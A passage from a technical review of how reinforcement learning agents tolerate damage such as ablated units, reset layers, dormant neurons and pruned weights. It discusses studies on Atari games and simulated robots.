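If the randomised agents had no extra backups, something else must explain their tolerance of noise. Dai and colleagues compared the networks' activations under different visual conditions, such as a noisy image or a reflective floor. The more the clusters of activations from different conditions overlap, the less the network distinguishes between those conditions. The clusters overlapped more in randomised agents than in agents trained without randomisation, so the randomised agents' networks had become less sensitive to features of the image that did not matter for the task.

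A policy can handle randomised visuals without duplicating any of its detectors. For example, a single channel that responds only to the target's colour would work against any background, but the agent would fail completely if that channel were lost. Randomisation rewards such a detector but doesn't penalise the network for having only one, because training never removes a channel.

### Resetting layers and freezing the memory

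Dai and colleagues also damaged whole layers through layer re-initialisation. This replaces one layer's trained weights with its weights from an earlier point in training, possibly the random ones it started with, and leaves the other layers unchanged. If the agent still succeeds, what that layer learned after that point was not essential.

Resetting the later layers to the weights they had after only a few epochs (rounds of data collection and updating), out of as many as 5,000, generally did little harm. In the Fetch agents, this was true even of resetting the final layer to its random starting weights. Resets to early and intermediate points in training did more harm to agents trained with randomised visuals, which suggests that their layers kept learning useful things for longer. The Jaco agent with randomised visuals and no arm readings had the hardest task and kept improving the longest.

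Tolerance to random weights differs from tolerance to ablation. A layer with random weights still passes on signals that the layers around it may be able to use, whereas a silenced layer passes on nothing that depends on the input. For example, nearly all the agents still worked when the LSTM was reset to its original random weights, so training its recurrent connections had been largely unnecessary. Dai and colleagues point out that these agents could still be using information from earlier time steps, because even an untrained recurrent layer retains traces of earlier inputs.

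To test whether the agents relied on memory, the researchers held the LSTM's state constant at its average, which stops it from carrying anything forward. This produced the clearest difference between the two kinds of agent. Arulkumaran's doctoral thesis, *Sample efficiency, transfer learning and interpretability for deep reinforcement learning* (2020), which includes the same work, reports that agents trained on ordinary visuals could succeed without complex recurrent processing, whereas all the randomised agents appeared to combine information over time.

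This is understandable given the randomised training, in which the colours changed at every step while the target stayed where it was. Combining several frames would help the policy separate the target from the changing background. Randomisation thus made the agents that coped best with noisy images more dependent on their memory and more vulnerable to losing it, although losing the entire memory is far more damaging than losing a single channel.

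### Does robustness to inputs go with robustness to damage?

There is a theoretical reason to expect some connection. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies whose return stays the same when all their weights change slightly. If the weights θ change by a small amount ε, the policy's average action μ in state s becomes approximately

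μ(s; θ + ε) ≈ μ(s; θ) + Jε

where the matrix J records how strongly each part of the action depends on each weight. A policy that keeps its return after the change in weights therefore also keeps it when something outside the network disturbs the actions by Jε. The proof has limits. Lee and Yoon's formula puts an upper bound on the size of the disturbances covered, so it does not guarantee any minimum tolerance. A real disturbance can also vary freely from moment to moment, while a fixed change in the weights produces a fixed pattern of errors.

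Their experiments used PPO with an additional step. At each update, the algorithm finds the small change in weights that would reduce the return most, then improves the policy's performance with that change in place. On three simulated walking, running and hopping robots, this made policies more robust to altered actions, physics and rewards. A simple navigation task suggests why. Ordinary PPO took the shortest route, through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the modified version kept a safer distance from them, which left room for errors from the camera, the motors or the network.

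Losing a unit is a much larger change than those Lee and Yoon analyse. Silencing a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. If a unit has 100 outgoing weights of size 0.1, silencing it moves the network a distance of 1 in the space of possible weights (the square root of 100 × 0.1²), which may be far outside the region where the return is stable.

In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) studied larger changes. They removed individual weights according to size from PPO controllers for three simulated legged robots, then tested the controllers with ordinary observations and with observations altered to mislead them. The robots differed widely in how well they withstood the misleading observations. The running robot, HalfCheetah, kept a return of about 1,500 out of 2,500 under a strong attack, whereas the return of the hopping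 robot, Hopper, fell to nearly zero under a much weaker one.

HalfCheetah did not clearly cope best with missing weights, as would be expected if the two kinds of robustness went together. Removing the largest weights raised the return of Hopper and of the walking robot, Walker2D, at some settings. When ul Abdeen and Jin removed weights within a narrow range of sizes from HalfCheetah under attack, its return fell at most settings. The comparison is rough, partly because Hopper had almost no return left to lose under the strong attack and partly because the number of weights removed varied. Most weights were small, so removing all those below even a low threshold took out most of the network, which may fully explain why removing small weights did so much damage.

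*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) provides a cleaner separation, though from outside reinforcement learning. Kurosawa tested networks that detect earthquakes and machine vibrations from eight sensor channels. One network had deliberate redundancy, with eight parallel branches and three output modules. During training, Kurosawa switched off each sensor at random 20% of the time. Each network's score was the probability that it ranked a real event above a non-event, so guessing would score 0.5.

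Simple networks withstood the loss of sensors as well as the redundant one did, but in heavy noise the redundant network scored 0.939 and the two simple convolutional ones between 0.532 and 0.572. Reducing the redundant network to one branch and one output module removed little of its advantage, so the spare parts were not the main reason for it. At a still higher noise level, leaving sensor failures out of training cut its score from 0.899 to 0.603. Kurosawa concludes that training was the dominant cause. But the simple networks had the same training and still scored close to chance, so some other feature of the redundant network's design must have mattered too.

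Training against some disturbances can fail to protect against others, as dim lighting showed with the Jaco agents. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trained simulated robots with a random physical fault, such as a weakened motor or a heavier body, in 80% of episodes. The resulting policies did better on average across the training conditions, but under some later faults they could do worse than policies trained without faults.

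None of these studies measured tolerance of both altered inputs and lost units across a large set of agents, which a direct answer requires. Pairs of agents with the same starting weights would make the comparison more precise. *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (2026) trained such pairs for simulated humanoid robots, with one network using domain randomisation and one not for each movement. The first-layer weights kept a similar overall pattern, but individual weights differed substantially, and networks midway between the two did not work for every movement. Ablating the same units in both networks in each pair would show whether randomisation had changed how much the policy depended on them.

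## Atari agents that depend on a handful of units

Dai and colleagues had to silence channels one by one to find the few that mattered. Norton trained Atari agents in which most of one layer became inactive during training, which made the units that mattered much easier to find. One agent played Pong at an expert level with only three of 64 units active.

### Frozen encoders and active units

Each agent takes the last four frames of the game as input. Three convolutional layers, called the encoder, turn them into 3,136 numbers. Two fully connected layers of 64 units follow, and the policy and the critic both use the output of the second. All the agents learned by PPO. In some, Norton set the encoder's weights at random and kept them fixed, so training changed only the later layers. In the others, training changed the whole network.

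Norton called a unit active if its average output over 1,000 sampled frames was above 0.01, and counted the active units in the first fully connected layer.

| Game | Active units of 64, frozen encoder | Active units of 64, fully trained | Norton's estimate of the variables describing the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1 to 11 | 58 to 64 | about 5 |
| Breakout | 17 to 26 | 51 to 59 | about 20 |
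| Space Invaders | 42 (two agents) | 61 | 40 or more |

A unit's average output can hide its importance if it matters only occasionally. A unit that outputs 1 in one frame out of 200, and zero otherwise, averages 0.005 and counts as inactive, even if those frames determine the game's outcome. Norton therefore ran two ablation tests. The keep test silences every inactive unit, and the remove test silences every active unit.

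In one Pong agent with three active units, silencing the other 61 lowered the score only from +15.2 to +14.8. Silencing the three active units lowered it to −21, the worst possible score. The other 61 therefore contributed little while the three were working and could not make up for their loss.

How much damage such a network tolerates depends almost entirely on which units are silenced. 95% of the layer can be silenced with almost no loss of performance if those units are inactive. But if the agent needs all three active units, silencing a random half of the layer's 64 units leaves all three intact only 12% of the time (32/64 × 31/63 × 30/62).

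### Six Pong agents and the limits of the remove test

Norton compared three frozen and three fully trained Pong agents over 100 episodes each. All six trained with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the one it just chose. The probability of a repeat rose to 25% as the agents improved.

| Encoder | Active units | Intact score | Score without the active units |
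|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | +14.1 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 7 | +18.4 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 11 | +18.7 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +14.4 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.6 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.5 | −21.0 |

Norton concludes that the active units are necessary however many there are, but neither the remove test nor the keep test measures redundancy in the trained agents. All 64 of their units were active, so the remove test deleted the entire layer. The next layer then receives the same input whatever is on the screen, and the agent repeats one action for the whole game. If the 64 units were exact copies of one another, the agent could lose any 63 of them without harm and would still score −21 in this test. The keep test changes nothing, because a fully active layer has no inactive units to silence.

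The six agents are also a selected group. Only about 3 in 20 frozen agents passed an early screening under this training recipe, and 2 of 14 fully trained agents reached expert level.

Norton describes a Pong score of −21 as random play, though it matches the score from repeating a single action at least as well. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, measured simple baselines across 55 Atari games. In Pong, random play averaged −20.9 and the best single repeated action scored −21.0. The choice between these two baselines matters in Freeway, though it makes no practical difference in Pong.

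### An agent with three active units

Norton looked more closely at another frozen Pong agent, trained without sticky actions, whose active units were 42, 47 and 54. For each unit, Norton calculated a Fisher ratio, which compares how much the unit's average output differs between actions with how much its output varies within each action. The ratios were 0.72 for unit 42, 0.80 for unit 47 and 0.014 for unit 54. Unit 54's average output was therefore nearly the same whether the agent moved up, moved down or stayed still, but silencing it still cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4.

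Norton's explanation is that unit 54 encodes value, meaning how well the agent can expect to do from its current position. The unit's output correlated with the value estimate at 0.52. Because the policy and the critic share both fully connected layers, three units have to serve both.

This cannot be the full explanation. Losing a unit that informed only the critic would have left the score unchanged, so unit 54 must also influence the policy. It is also not unusual in tracking value, since unit 42 had a correlation of 0.51. Norton adds that a small network could predict the value almost perfectly from the three units together (an R² of 0.993, where 1 is perfect). This is to be expected if the target was the critic's own output, because nearly all the critic's information about the screen passes through those three units.

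A unit can matter to the policy without distinguishing between actions by itself. Unit 54 might, for example, signal whether the ball is approaching. If the agent moved up and down equally often in either case, the unit's Fisher ratio would be near zero, but the agent could still need the signal to know when to follow the ball. The sudden shift to zero, rather than the loss of information, might also have done the damage. Holding unit 54 at its average would help separate these explanations.

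After losing a third of its active units, the agent still won by an average of seven points and kept 70% of its return on a normalised scale where −21 is zero. Norton nevertheless calls the 12-point drop catastrophic.

### Does a harder game need more units?

Norton originally argued that the number of active units measures a game's complexity because a random encoder happens to provide only a few useful signals about a simple game, and units without a useful signal become inactive. But a trained encoder can produce new signals until all the units in the layer are in use.

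Varying the width of the layer seemed to support this. A Pong agent with 32 units ended with 5 active ones. Three agents with 64 units ended with 3, 6 and 8, and two with 128 units ended with 5 and 14. The count was clearly not a fixed share of the layer, so a percentage from one network may not hold for another. Five active units leave 84% of a 32-unit layer unused, but 96% of a 128-unit layer.

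Other evidence for the complexity argument was weaker. Norton reasoned that sticky actions make Pong harder and reported that they raised the number of active units from 1–3 to 5–11, but the individual runs do not show this. Five agents trained without sticky actions had 3–8 active units, while the agents with only 1 or 2 had trained with sticky actions at full strength throughout.

The timing is also a problem for the argument. Norton tracked the three frozen agents in the Pong table through training. Each had 14 active units after 5 million steps, and the counts settled at 11, 7 and 5 by 15 to 30 million. Average scores did not rise above zero until 50 to 135 million steps, so the agents had not first mastered the game and then dropped the units they didn't need.

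In November 2026, Norton traced the silent units to a property of the layer's inputs called the offset:

offset = length of the average input / √(total variance of the inputs)

A large offset means that the inputs are tightly grouped far from zero. For example, a ReLU unit with one input, a weight of −1 and no bias is active about half the time if its input ranges from −1 to 1, but is dead if the input ranges from 9 to 11. A Pong screen is mostly a bright, unchanging background, which gives the layer a median offset of 27.5, compared with 2.9 for Breakout and 1.3 for Space Invaders. Pong also has the fewest active units of the three games.

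Norton then deliberately changed the offset. Six Breakout agents with unaltered encoders ended with 15 to 21 live units. All 24 agents with a raised offset ended with fewer, and the median at each of the four raised levels was between 0 and 2. In Pong, subtracting the average screen lowered the offset and kept nearly the whole layer alive, so Norton withdrew the claim about complexity. Those agents also reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, whereas none of the agents with unaltered screens did so in 50 million. These changes also altered the overall size of the inputs, so the experiments on agents do not completely isolate the effect of the offset. The problem can also occur with trained encoders. *Impoola* found that dormant units, whose output is close to zero compared with the rest of their layer, were especially common in the same position.

 

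*Impoola* (2025) examined PPO agents on Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, and its encoders were fully trained.

The number of units an agent uses is therefore a poor guide to the number the game requires. Three active units were enough to play Pong at an expert level, so an agent that uses 60 may not need them all. In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) reached a similar conclusion by evolving networks of 6 to 18 neurons. Given a separately learned, compressed description of the screen, these networks played some Atari games competitively.

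Norton did not run the silencing tests on the Pong agents with the average screen subtracted, so it is unknown whether their extra live units are spare copies or idle. The tests failed in three other experiments, including one on Breakout agents with trained encoders.

### The participation ratio

Norton used a second measure, the participation ratio, to estimate how many independent signals a layer carries. The calculation starts with the activations of all the units over many frames and finds the separate directions in which they vary. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, then

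participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the ratio as a soft count. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10, and adding a direction with a tiny variance barely changes it.

If two units each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the variances along the two directions are both 1, and the ratio is 2²/2 = 2. If the units are instead identical, the variances are 2 and 0, and the ratio is 2²/4 = 1. A correlation of 0.5 gives variances of 1.5 and 0.5 and a ratio of 1.6.

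A low ratio can mean that units copy one another, but a formula in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* shows that the ratio also falls when some units vary much more than others. Two uncorrelated units with variances of 9 and 1 have a ratio of 10²/82, or 1.22. Two equally variable units with a correlation of 0.8 have the same ratio, although they share information and the uncorrelated units do not.

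### Are trained Breakout agents redundant?

Norton found that a fully trained Breakout agent had many active units but a low participation ratio, while frozen agents had fewer active units and a higher ratio.

| Agents | Active units | Ratio with sticky actions | Score with sticky actions | Ratio without | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained (one agent) | 51 to 56 | 3.63 | 298 | 8.94 | 388 |
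| Frozen, trained without sticky actions (three) | 20 to 24 | 9.9 to 10.8 | 26 to 130 | 7.7 to 11.6 | 221 to 351 |
| Frozen, trained with sticky actions (three) | 17 to 25 | 12.6 to 16.7 | 49 to 63 | not tested | not tested |

Norton interprets the trained agent's 51 active units and ratio of 3.63 as redundancy, and gives two reasons to expect it. Spreading one signal over many units averages out noise during training, and a trained encoder can supply the same signal to any number of units. A frozen encoder cannot create new signals, so its agents must rely on the few distinct ones it already provides.

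The measurements do not establish this explanation, though it is plausible. Norton counted active units in the first fully connected layer but calculated the ratio from the second layer's output, so the two figures describe different units. If all 64 units in the second layer varied equally, a correlation of about 0.5 between every pair would produce a ratio of 3.63. Three or four strongly varying, uncorrelated units among 60 nearly constant ones would produce about the same ratio without any redundancy.

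The gap between trained and frozen agents also depends on the test conditions. Without sticky actions, when both kinds of agent played well, the trained agent's ratio of 8.94 fell within the frozen agents' range. With sticky actions, the frozen agents played far worse and so saw different parts of the game. That alone could change how their units varied.

The estimate was unstable. With sticky actions, the trained agent's ratio was 9.62 over 30 episodes but 3.63 over 100. Chun and colleagues show that small samples usually make the ratio too low, so that bias cannot explain why the ratio fell as the sample grew. A second trained Breakout agent supports Norton's result. Its ratio was 3.67 over 100 episodes and stayed between 2.9 and 4.2 throughout training.

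Trained Pong agents with low ratios tended to play better. The four with ratios of 12.6 or less reached expert level, and the five with ratios of 17.7 or more did not. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* found a similar tendency with a related measure.

In that 2022 study of 60 Atari games and five kinds of agent, higher scores went with a lower effective dimension in a layer of 512 units. For the three frozen agents in the Pong table, the ratio instead rose with score, from 9.6 to 11.7 to 13.7. Removing random subsets of a trained agent's units would show whether a low ratio goes with greater tolerance of damage, but nobody in either study did this.

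### Freeway and the score of an unused network

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. A car knocks the chicken back but does not end the game, so constantly pressing "up" works fairly well. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues found that repeating the best single action scored 21.0, while random play scored 0.

| Agent | Active units | Intact score | Score without the active units |
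|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| Frozen | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Frozen | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Frozen | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Fully trained | 16 | 21.9 | 22.0 |
| Fully trained | 62 | 30 to 31 | 0.0 |

The agent with no active units scored 21.1. Both of its fully connected layers were silent, so the remaining biases made it choose "up" whatever was on the screen. The agents with 4 and 16 active units also scored just as well after Norton silenced those units. On a cumulative ablation curve, they would look almost unaffected by the loss of units, but only because their play did not depend on the layer. Fully trained agents also behaved this way in 17 to 25% of cases.

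Norton treats the two frozen agents whose scores fell to zero as genuinely dependent on their active units, but they may have needed those units only for a constant signal favouring "up". When intact, both scored about 21, no better than pressing "up" throughout. A unit can supply such a signal without carrying any information about the cars, and silencing it may leave the biases favouring another action, such as standing still. Results from the agent with five active units support this reading. It scored 0 when the active units in its first layer were silenced, but 22.4, slightly more than when intact, when those in its second layer were silenced. Holding the first-layer units at their average outputs would show whether the agent used them to respond to the cars.

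The agent with 62 active units, by contrast, must have responded to the screen, because no single repeated action scores 30. Ten other trained agents scored between 33.3 and 33.8. Removing their active units lowered their scores to between 0 and 21.5, the range that fixed actions can produce.

For an ablation study of Freeway, the best fixed action is therefore a better baseline than random play. An agent that scores 22 barely beats that baseline, so it has almost no advantage to lose, however many units an experimenter removes. Pong and Breakout are safer tests. The best fixed action scores −21 in Pong and 3 in Breakout, so an agent that plays either game well must be responding to the screen.

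## Inactive units and prunable weights in Atari and locomotion agents

Norton's nearly silent layers mostly followed an encoder with frozen, random weights. Units also fall silent in ordinary agents that train their whole network. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tracked such units in Atari players and simulated robots and called them dormant. Other researchers have deleted most of an agent's weights, often without lowering its score. These results suggest that agents have many more units and weights than they need, but they do not measure what happens when a trained agent suddenly loses working units.

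### The dormancy score

The score compares a unit's average output with that of its layer. For unit i in a layer of H units,

sᵢ = mean|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σₖ mean|hₖ(x)|]

where hᵢ(x) is the unit's output for observation x, and each mean is taken over a batch of observations. The unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

Suppose the four units of a layer have average outputs of 6, 1.9, 0.1 and 0. The layer's mean is 2, so the scores are 3, 0.95, 0.05 and 0. Only the last unit is dormant with τ = 0, while the last two are dormant with τ = 0.1. If every output became ten times larger, the scores would stay the same, so layers of different scales can be compared. Norton's fixed cut-off of 0.01 does not adjust for scale in this way.

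The score measures the size of a unit's output, not how much information it carries. A unit that outputs 5 on every screen has a high score but gives the next layer no information about the game. Units with low scores can still matter, as Dai and colleagues' nearly dead channel did.

### Why units go dormant

Most of Sokar and colleagues' experiments used the deep Q-network (DQN), which has no separate actor. One network estimates Q(s, a) for every joystick action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so any unit can affect behaviour. The share of units with a score of exactly zero rose steadily during training, with five seeds per experiment. Dormant units accumulated too in both the actor and the critic of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. SAC was trained on the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and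 the four-legged Ant.

Dormancy may differ in newer and larger networks. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found that dormancy rose in large critics but hardly at all in the actors trained alongside them, so a critic's dormancy can't be used to estimate how many of the policy's units are spare.

Sokar and colleagues traced the problem to the way agents learn from their own predictions. Like the critic in DDPG, DQN moves its estimates towards targets that depend on its estimates for the next state. These next-state estimates come from a slightly older copy of the network, so the targets change as the network learns.

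To isolate the effect of shifting targets, the researchers trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures for 100 passes through the data. The number of dormant units fell when the labels were fixed, but when the researchers shuffled the labels every 20 passes, the number rose sharply at each shuffle. They then trained DQN on a fixed store of recorded games, so the agent's play no longer changed its data, and dormant units still accumulated. Replacing the moving targets with fixed random ones reversed the trend, which suggests that shifting targets were the main cause.

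DQN normally updates its weights once for every four steps of play. Updating more often on the same amount of experience increased the number of dormant units, and the agents' scores fell. A lower learning rate helped but did not solve the problem. Doubling or quadrupling the width of every layer left the dormant share about the same, so wider networks had more dormant units in total.

### What pruning dormant units shows

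When Sokar and colleagues permanently removed every unit they found dormant during DQN training, the agent's performance did not change. They also pruned dormant units from SAC agents every 200,000 steps, again with no change in performance. In *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) started with a fifth of a full network, then added connections and pruned fully dormant units during training, which improved performance on HalfCheetah.

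Deleting a unit that always outputs zero cannot change the network's current behaviour, but it could hurt later learning, since the unit might have become active and useful. In the experiment, the pruned agents learned just as well. Sokar and colleagues also found that dormant units tended to stay dormant.

Inactive units are unused capacity rather than redundancy, because silencing one makes no difference even when the rest of its layer is already damaged.

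A dormant unit can still become active in two cases. First, damage to an earlier layer can switch it on. If one earlier unit contributes −3 to the dormant unit's total and another contributes +2, the total is −1 and the output is zero. Silencing the first earlier unit raises the total to 2, which activates the dormant unit. Second, a damaged agent may reach screens that were missing from the batch used to calculate the scores, and the unit may respond to those. The unit is not a backup in either case, because it was not trained to replace anything.

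A fault that disables a random 20% of a layer still disables about 20% of its active units, however many dormant units the layer contains, so the dormant units do not protect the active ones.

#### Recycling units during training

Sokar and colleagues propose a remedy, ReDo, which at regular intervals gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The unit therefore has no effect at first, but it can learn a new role. Across 17 Atari games, ReDo reduced dormancy and improved DQN's scores, especially when the agent made many updates per step.

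ReDo did not improve SAC on the simulated robots when the networks were their normal size. The researchers attribute this to the networks already being large enough for these tasks. To test this, they trained smaller networks on Ant with five seeds. At half the usual width, the average return was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it. This fits their explanation, but the results varied by several hundred points in both groups, so the difference may be due to chance.

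ReDo also provided a rough test of what happens when active units are lost. Sokar and colleagues tried recycling random units or those with the highest scores instead of dormant ones, and performance collapsed in both cases. Recycling sets a unit's outgoing weights to zero, so its initial effect is the same as an ablation. But they repeated it every 1,000 steps, on a share of units that fell gradually from 10% to zero. At 10% a time, seven rounds of random recycling would reset about 52% of the units at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). The collapse therefore shows that the agents could not learn under repeated disruption, but not whether a trained agent could survive a single loss of 10%.

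### Units that are active but no longer learn

Other researchers question whether activity is the right measure, because a unit can be active but no longer able to learn, or nearly inactive but still learning. ReGraMa, a method from 2025, checks whether the training signal still updates a unit, rather than how large the unit's output is.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, take a similar approach to teams of agents that learn to cooperate. For each unit, they divide the length of its gradient g (the training signal for its incoming weights) by the length of the weight vector w. They average this ratio over time and compare it with the average for the layer:

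relative update activity = mean(‖g‖/‖w‖) for the unit / layer average of the same quantity

A unit is stagnant if the ratio of its gradient's length to its weight vector's length, divided by the layer's average ratio, is below 0.25. For example, a unit with a weight vector of length 10 and a gradient of length 0.01 has a ratio of 0.001. If the layer's average is 0.01, the unit's relative activity is 0.1, so it is stagnant, though its output could still be among the largest in the layer.

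The researchers tested several algorithms on payoff games, a predator-prey task and battles in the video game StarCraft. The numbers of stagnant and dormant units followed different trends, and ReDo did not fix stagnation. In one experiment, two agents learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first, but their final estimates of its payoffs were less accurate than when they had first learned it. Artificially weakening the training signal to more units increased the error, though this would impair learning in almost any network.

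Stagnant units may hold knowledge that the team still needs, so pruning them as if they were dormant could destroy useful behaviour. Liu and colleagues' remedy therefore keeps a frozen copy of each stagnant unit and adds a new, trainable unit beside it.

Most stagnant units were in the mixing network, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. In QMIX, one of the algorithms tested, each agent chooses actions from its own estimates and the mixing network is used only in training, so deleting all of it afterwards would not affect play. A count of stagnant units therefore measures how well a team can continue to learn, but it is a poor guide to how much damage its policies can withstand.

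### Lottery tickets and imitation

Pruning studies usually remove individual weights rather than whole units. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that have been removed, so a network with 95% sparsity keeps one weight in 20. Many of these studies build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task on its own.

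In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) searched for such subnetworks by repeating three steps.

1. Train the network.
2. Delete the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their original starting values and train again.

Each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, so a fraction 0.8ⁿ is left after n rounds. Passing 95% sparsity takes 14 rounds, and the network is retrained from the beginning after each one.

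Vischer and colleagues compared agents trained by reward with agents trained to imitate an expert. They ran 15 seeds on cart-pole and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and 10 on each of several simulated robots. The imitators kept their performance with a larger share of their weights removed. According to *RLx2* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the most that could be removed in Vischer and colleagues' study without loss of performance was about 95%.

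This is probably because learning from reward is harder than copying an expert. A reward-trained agent must explore and work out which actions led to success, while an imitator is given the expert's action probabilities. Both end up performing the same task, so some of the extra weights are probably needed to find a good policy rather than to carry it out. Tan and colleagues found a similar difference on Ant. A network with a suitable fixed set of connections imitated an expert almost as well as a full network did, but it performed significantly worse than the full network when trained by reward.

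The sparsity at which training fails may therefore underestimate how small a working policy can be. But a particular trained network may not be able to lose that many weights. A small imitator shows only that some small network can perform the task, and the larger network may perform it differently.

#### Which connections survived

The position of the surviving weights mattered more than their starting values. When Vischer and colleagues shuffled the starting values within each layer but kept the same connections, most fully connected networks learned about as well as before. When they also shuffled the connections, the networks generally failed at lower sparsity. Starting values mattered more in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones.

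Many of the deleted weights came from inputs that the task did not require. Walker2D agents could reach full performance when trained on 11 of their 22 inputs, whereas Ant agents needed 22 of 28. In cart-pole, pruning removed the cart's position and speed and left only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Agents trained on only those two inputs still learned the task. In a miniature version of Space Invaders, pruning removed information about bullets more than one step away from the player.

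The network doesn't use the weights attached to irrelevant inputs, so removing them is not evidence that it has backup copies of the information it needs. The share of weights that can be removed also depends on which inputs the designer includes. Adding 100 irrelevant inputs would let an experimenter delete a larger share without making the policy more robust.

### Gradual pruning that raises Atari scores

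In *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024) pruned the network while it was learning. They began after 20% of training, stopped at 80%, and trained the remaining weights for the rest of the run. If p is the progress through the pruning period, from 0 to 1, and s_F is the final sparsity, the sparsity at that point is

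s = s_F × [1 − (1 − p)³]

With a final sparsity of 95%, the network loses 83% of its weights in the first half of the pruning period, when the agent still has plenty of time to adapt.

The main tests used 15 Atari games with five seeds each. The researchers tripled the width of the convolutional layers in a 15-layer DQN. Pruning 90% or 95% of the weights raised the combined score by 33%, and pruning 99% left it unchanged.

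These percentages look more impressive than they are because the starting network is wide. Tripling the width of two neighbouring layers multiplies the number of weights between them by nine. Keeping 1% of those weights therefore leaves about 9% of the number in the normal-width network, and keeping 5% leaves about 45%.

The scores rose because the pruned agents learned better. Widening the networks lowered scores without pruning but raised them with it. Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined four games more closely and found that pruning kept the weights smaller and reduced the number of dormant units. They also retrained the final set of connections from their original starting weights, and the resulting agent did worse than both the pruned and the unpruned networks. The benefit therefore depended on removing connections gradually, as well as on which connections remained.

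The benefit of pruning also depended on the agent and the task. DQN gained little when it used its original, smaller convolutional network. Agents limited to 100,000 steps of play did not gain. SAC showed clear gains on only two of five simulated robot tasks, Walker2d and Ant.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

#### Connections that move during training

Tan and colleagues' method, RLx2, trains only a fraction of a network's connections at a time, starting with a random set. Every 10,000 steps, it deletes some of the weakest connections and adds the same number where the training signal is strongest. It also changes the critic's training to make its estimates more reliable.

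They tested it with SAC and with TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses two critics. For each task, they reported the highest sparsity at which the agent's return stayed within about 3% of the full network's, averaged over eight seeds. This choice of sparsity is why the scores in the table below are near 100%. The last column shows agents that had the same critic improvements but kept their random connections throughout.

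| Task (TD3) | Actor weights removed | Return with RLx2, % of full network | Return with fixed random connections, % of full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 99.8 | 86.1 |
| Hopper | 98% | 97.0 | 84.2 |
| Walker2d | 97% | 98.1 | 83.8 |
| Ant | 96% | 103.9 | 80.2 |

Even agents with random connections kept at least 80% of the return, because they had learned with those connections from the beginning. Choosing better connections recovered most of the remaining return. Without the critic improvements, agents with fixed random connections averaged only 59%, so the training method accounted for much of the apparent tolerance.

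#### Patterns that suit computer hardware

Deleting weights scattered through a network rarely makes it run faster on ordinary hardware. *RNM-TD3* (2026) therefore uses a regular pattern in which each group of M neighbouring weights has at most N nonzero weights. A 2:4 pattern, for example, keeps two weights in every four. As in RLx2, the set of weights kept can change during training. The table gives the best pattern at each sparsity, with returns scaled so that the full network's return is 1.

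| Task | 50% removed | 75% removed | 87.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Walker2d | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The agents in *RNM-TD3* outperform the full network on all four tasks only at 50% sparsity, although the paper claims they do so at 50% to 75%. The 14% gain on Ant is also uncertain, because the standard deviation of the full network's return on that task was about 30% of its average.

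How many weights a Humanoid policy can lose depends strongly on the training method. With about 87.5% of the weights removed, the hardware-friendly agent kept 28% of the full network's return, RLx2 kept 64%, and an older method called DS-TD3 kept 102%.

The Humanoid agents sometimes failed early in training, possibly because sparse connections can cut the path from an important sensor, such as one in the knee, to the motors that need it. The remaining weights then grow to compensate until the output reaches its limit, and the robot repeats the same action. With one setting, this happened in about 80% of runs. Choosing new random connections whenever the pattern stopped changing prevented these failures.

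#### Random pruning before training

Ma and colleagues used the simplest method, deleting random weights once before training and neither removing nor restoring any afterward. They removed between 10% and 90% of the weights from SAC and DDPG agents, then trained the agents on four difficult control tasks, including a humanoid and a dog.

The effect depended on network size. Networks of about 109 million weights earned higher returns as sparsity rose, up to 40% more than the full network. Networks of about 4.5 million weights gained slightly at low sparsity and did much worse at high sparsity.

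The number of weights left explains much of this difference. At 90% sparsity, the large network still has about 10.9 million weights, more than twice as many as the small network had before pruning, while the small one has about 450,000. Large full networks also trained badly, with many dormant units in their critics, and sparsity largely prevented this. As in the Atari experiments, the sparse agents compared well partly because the full networks had learned poorly.

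### Why pruning overstates tolerance of sudden damage

#### The network can adapt

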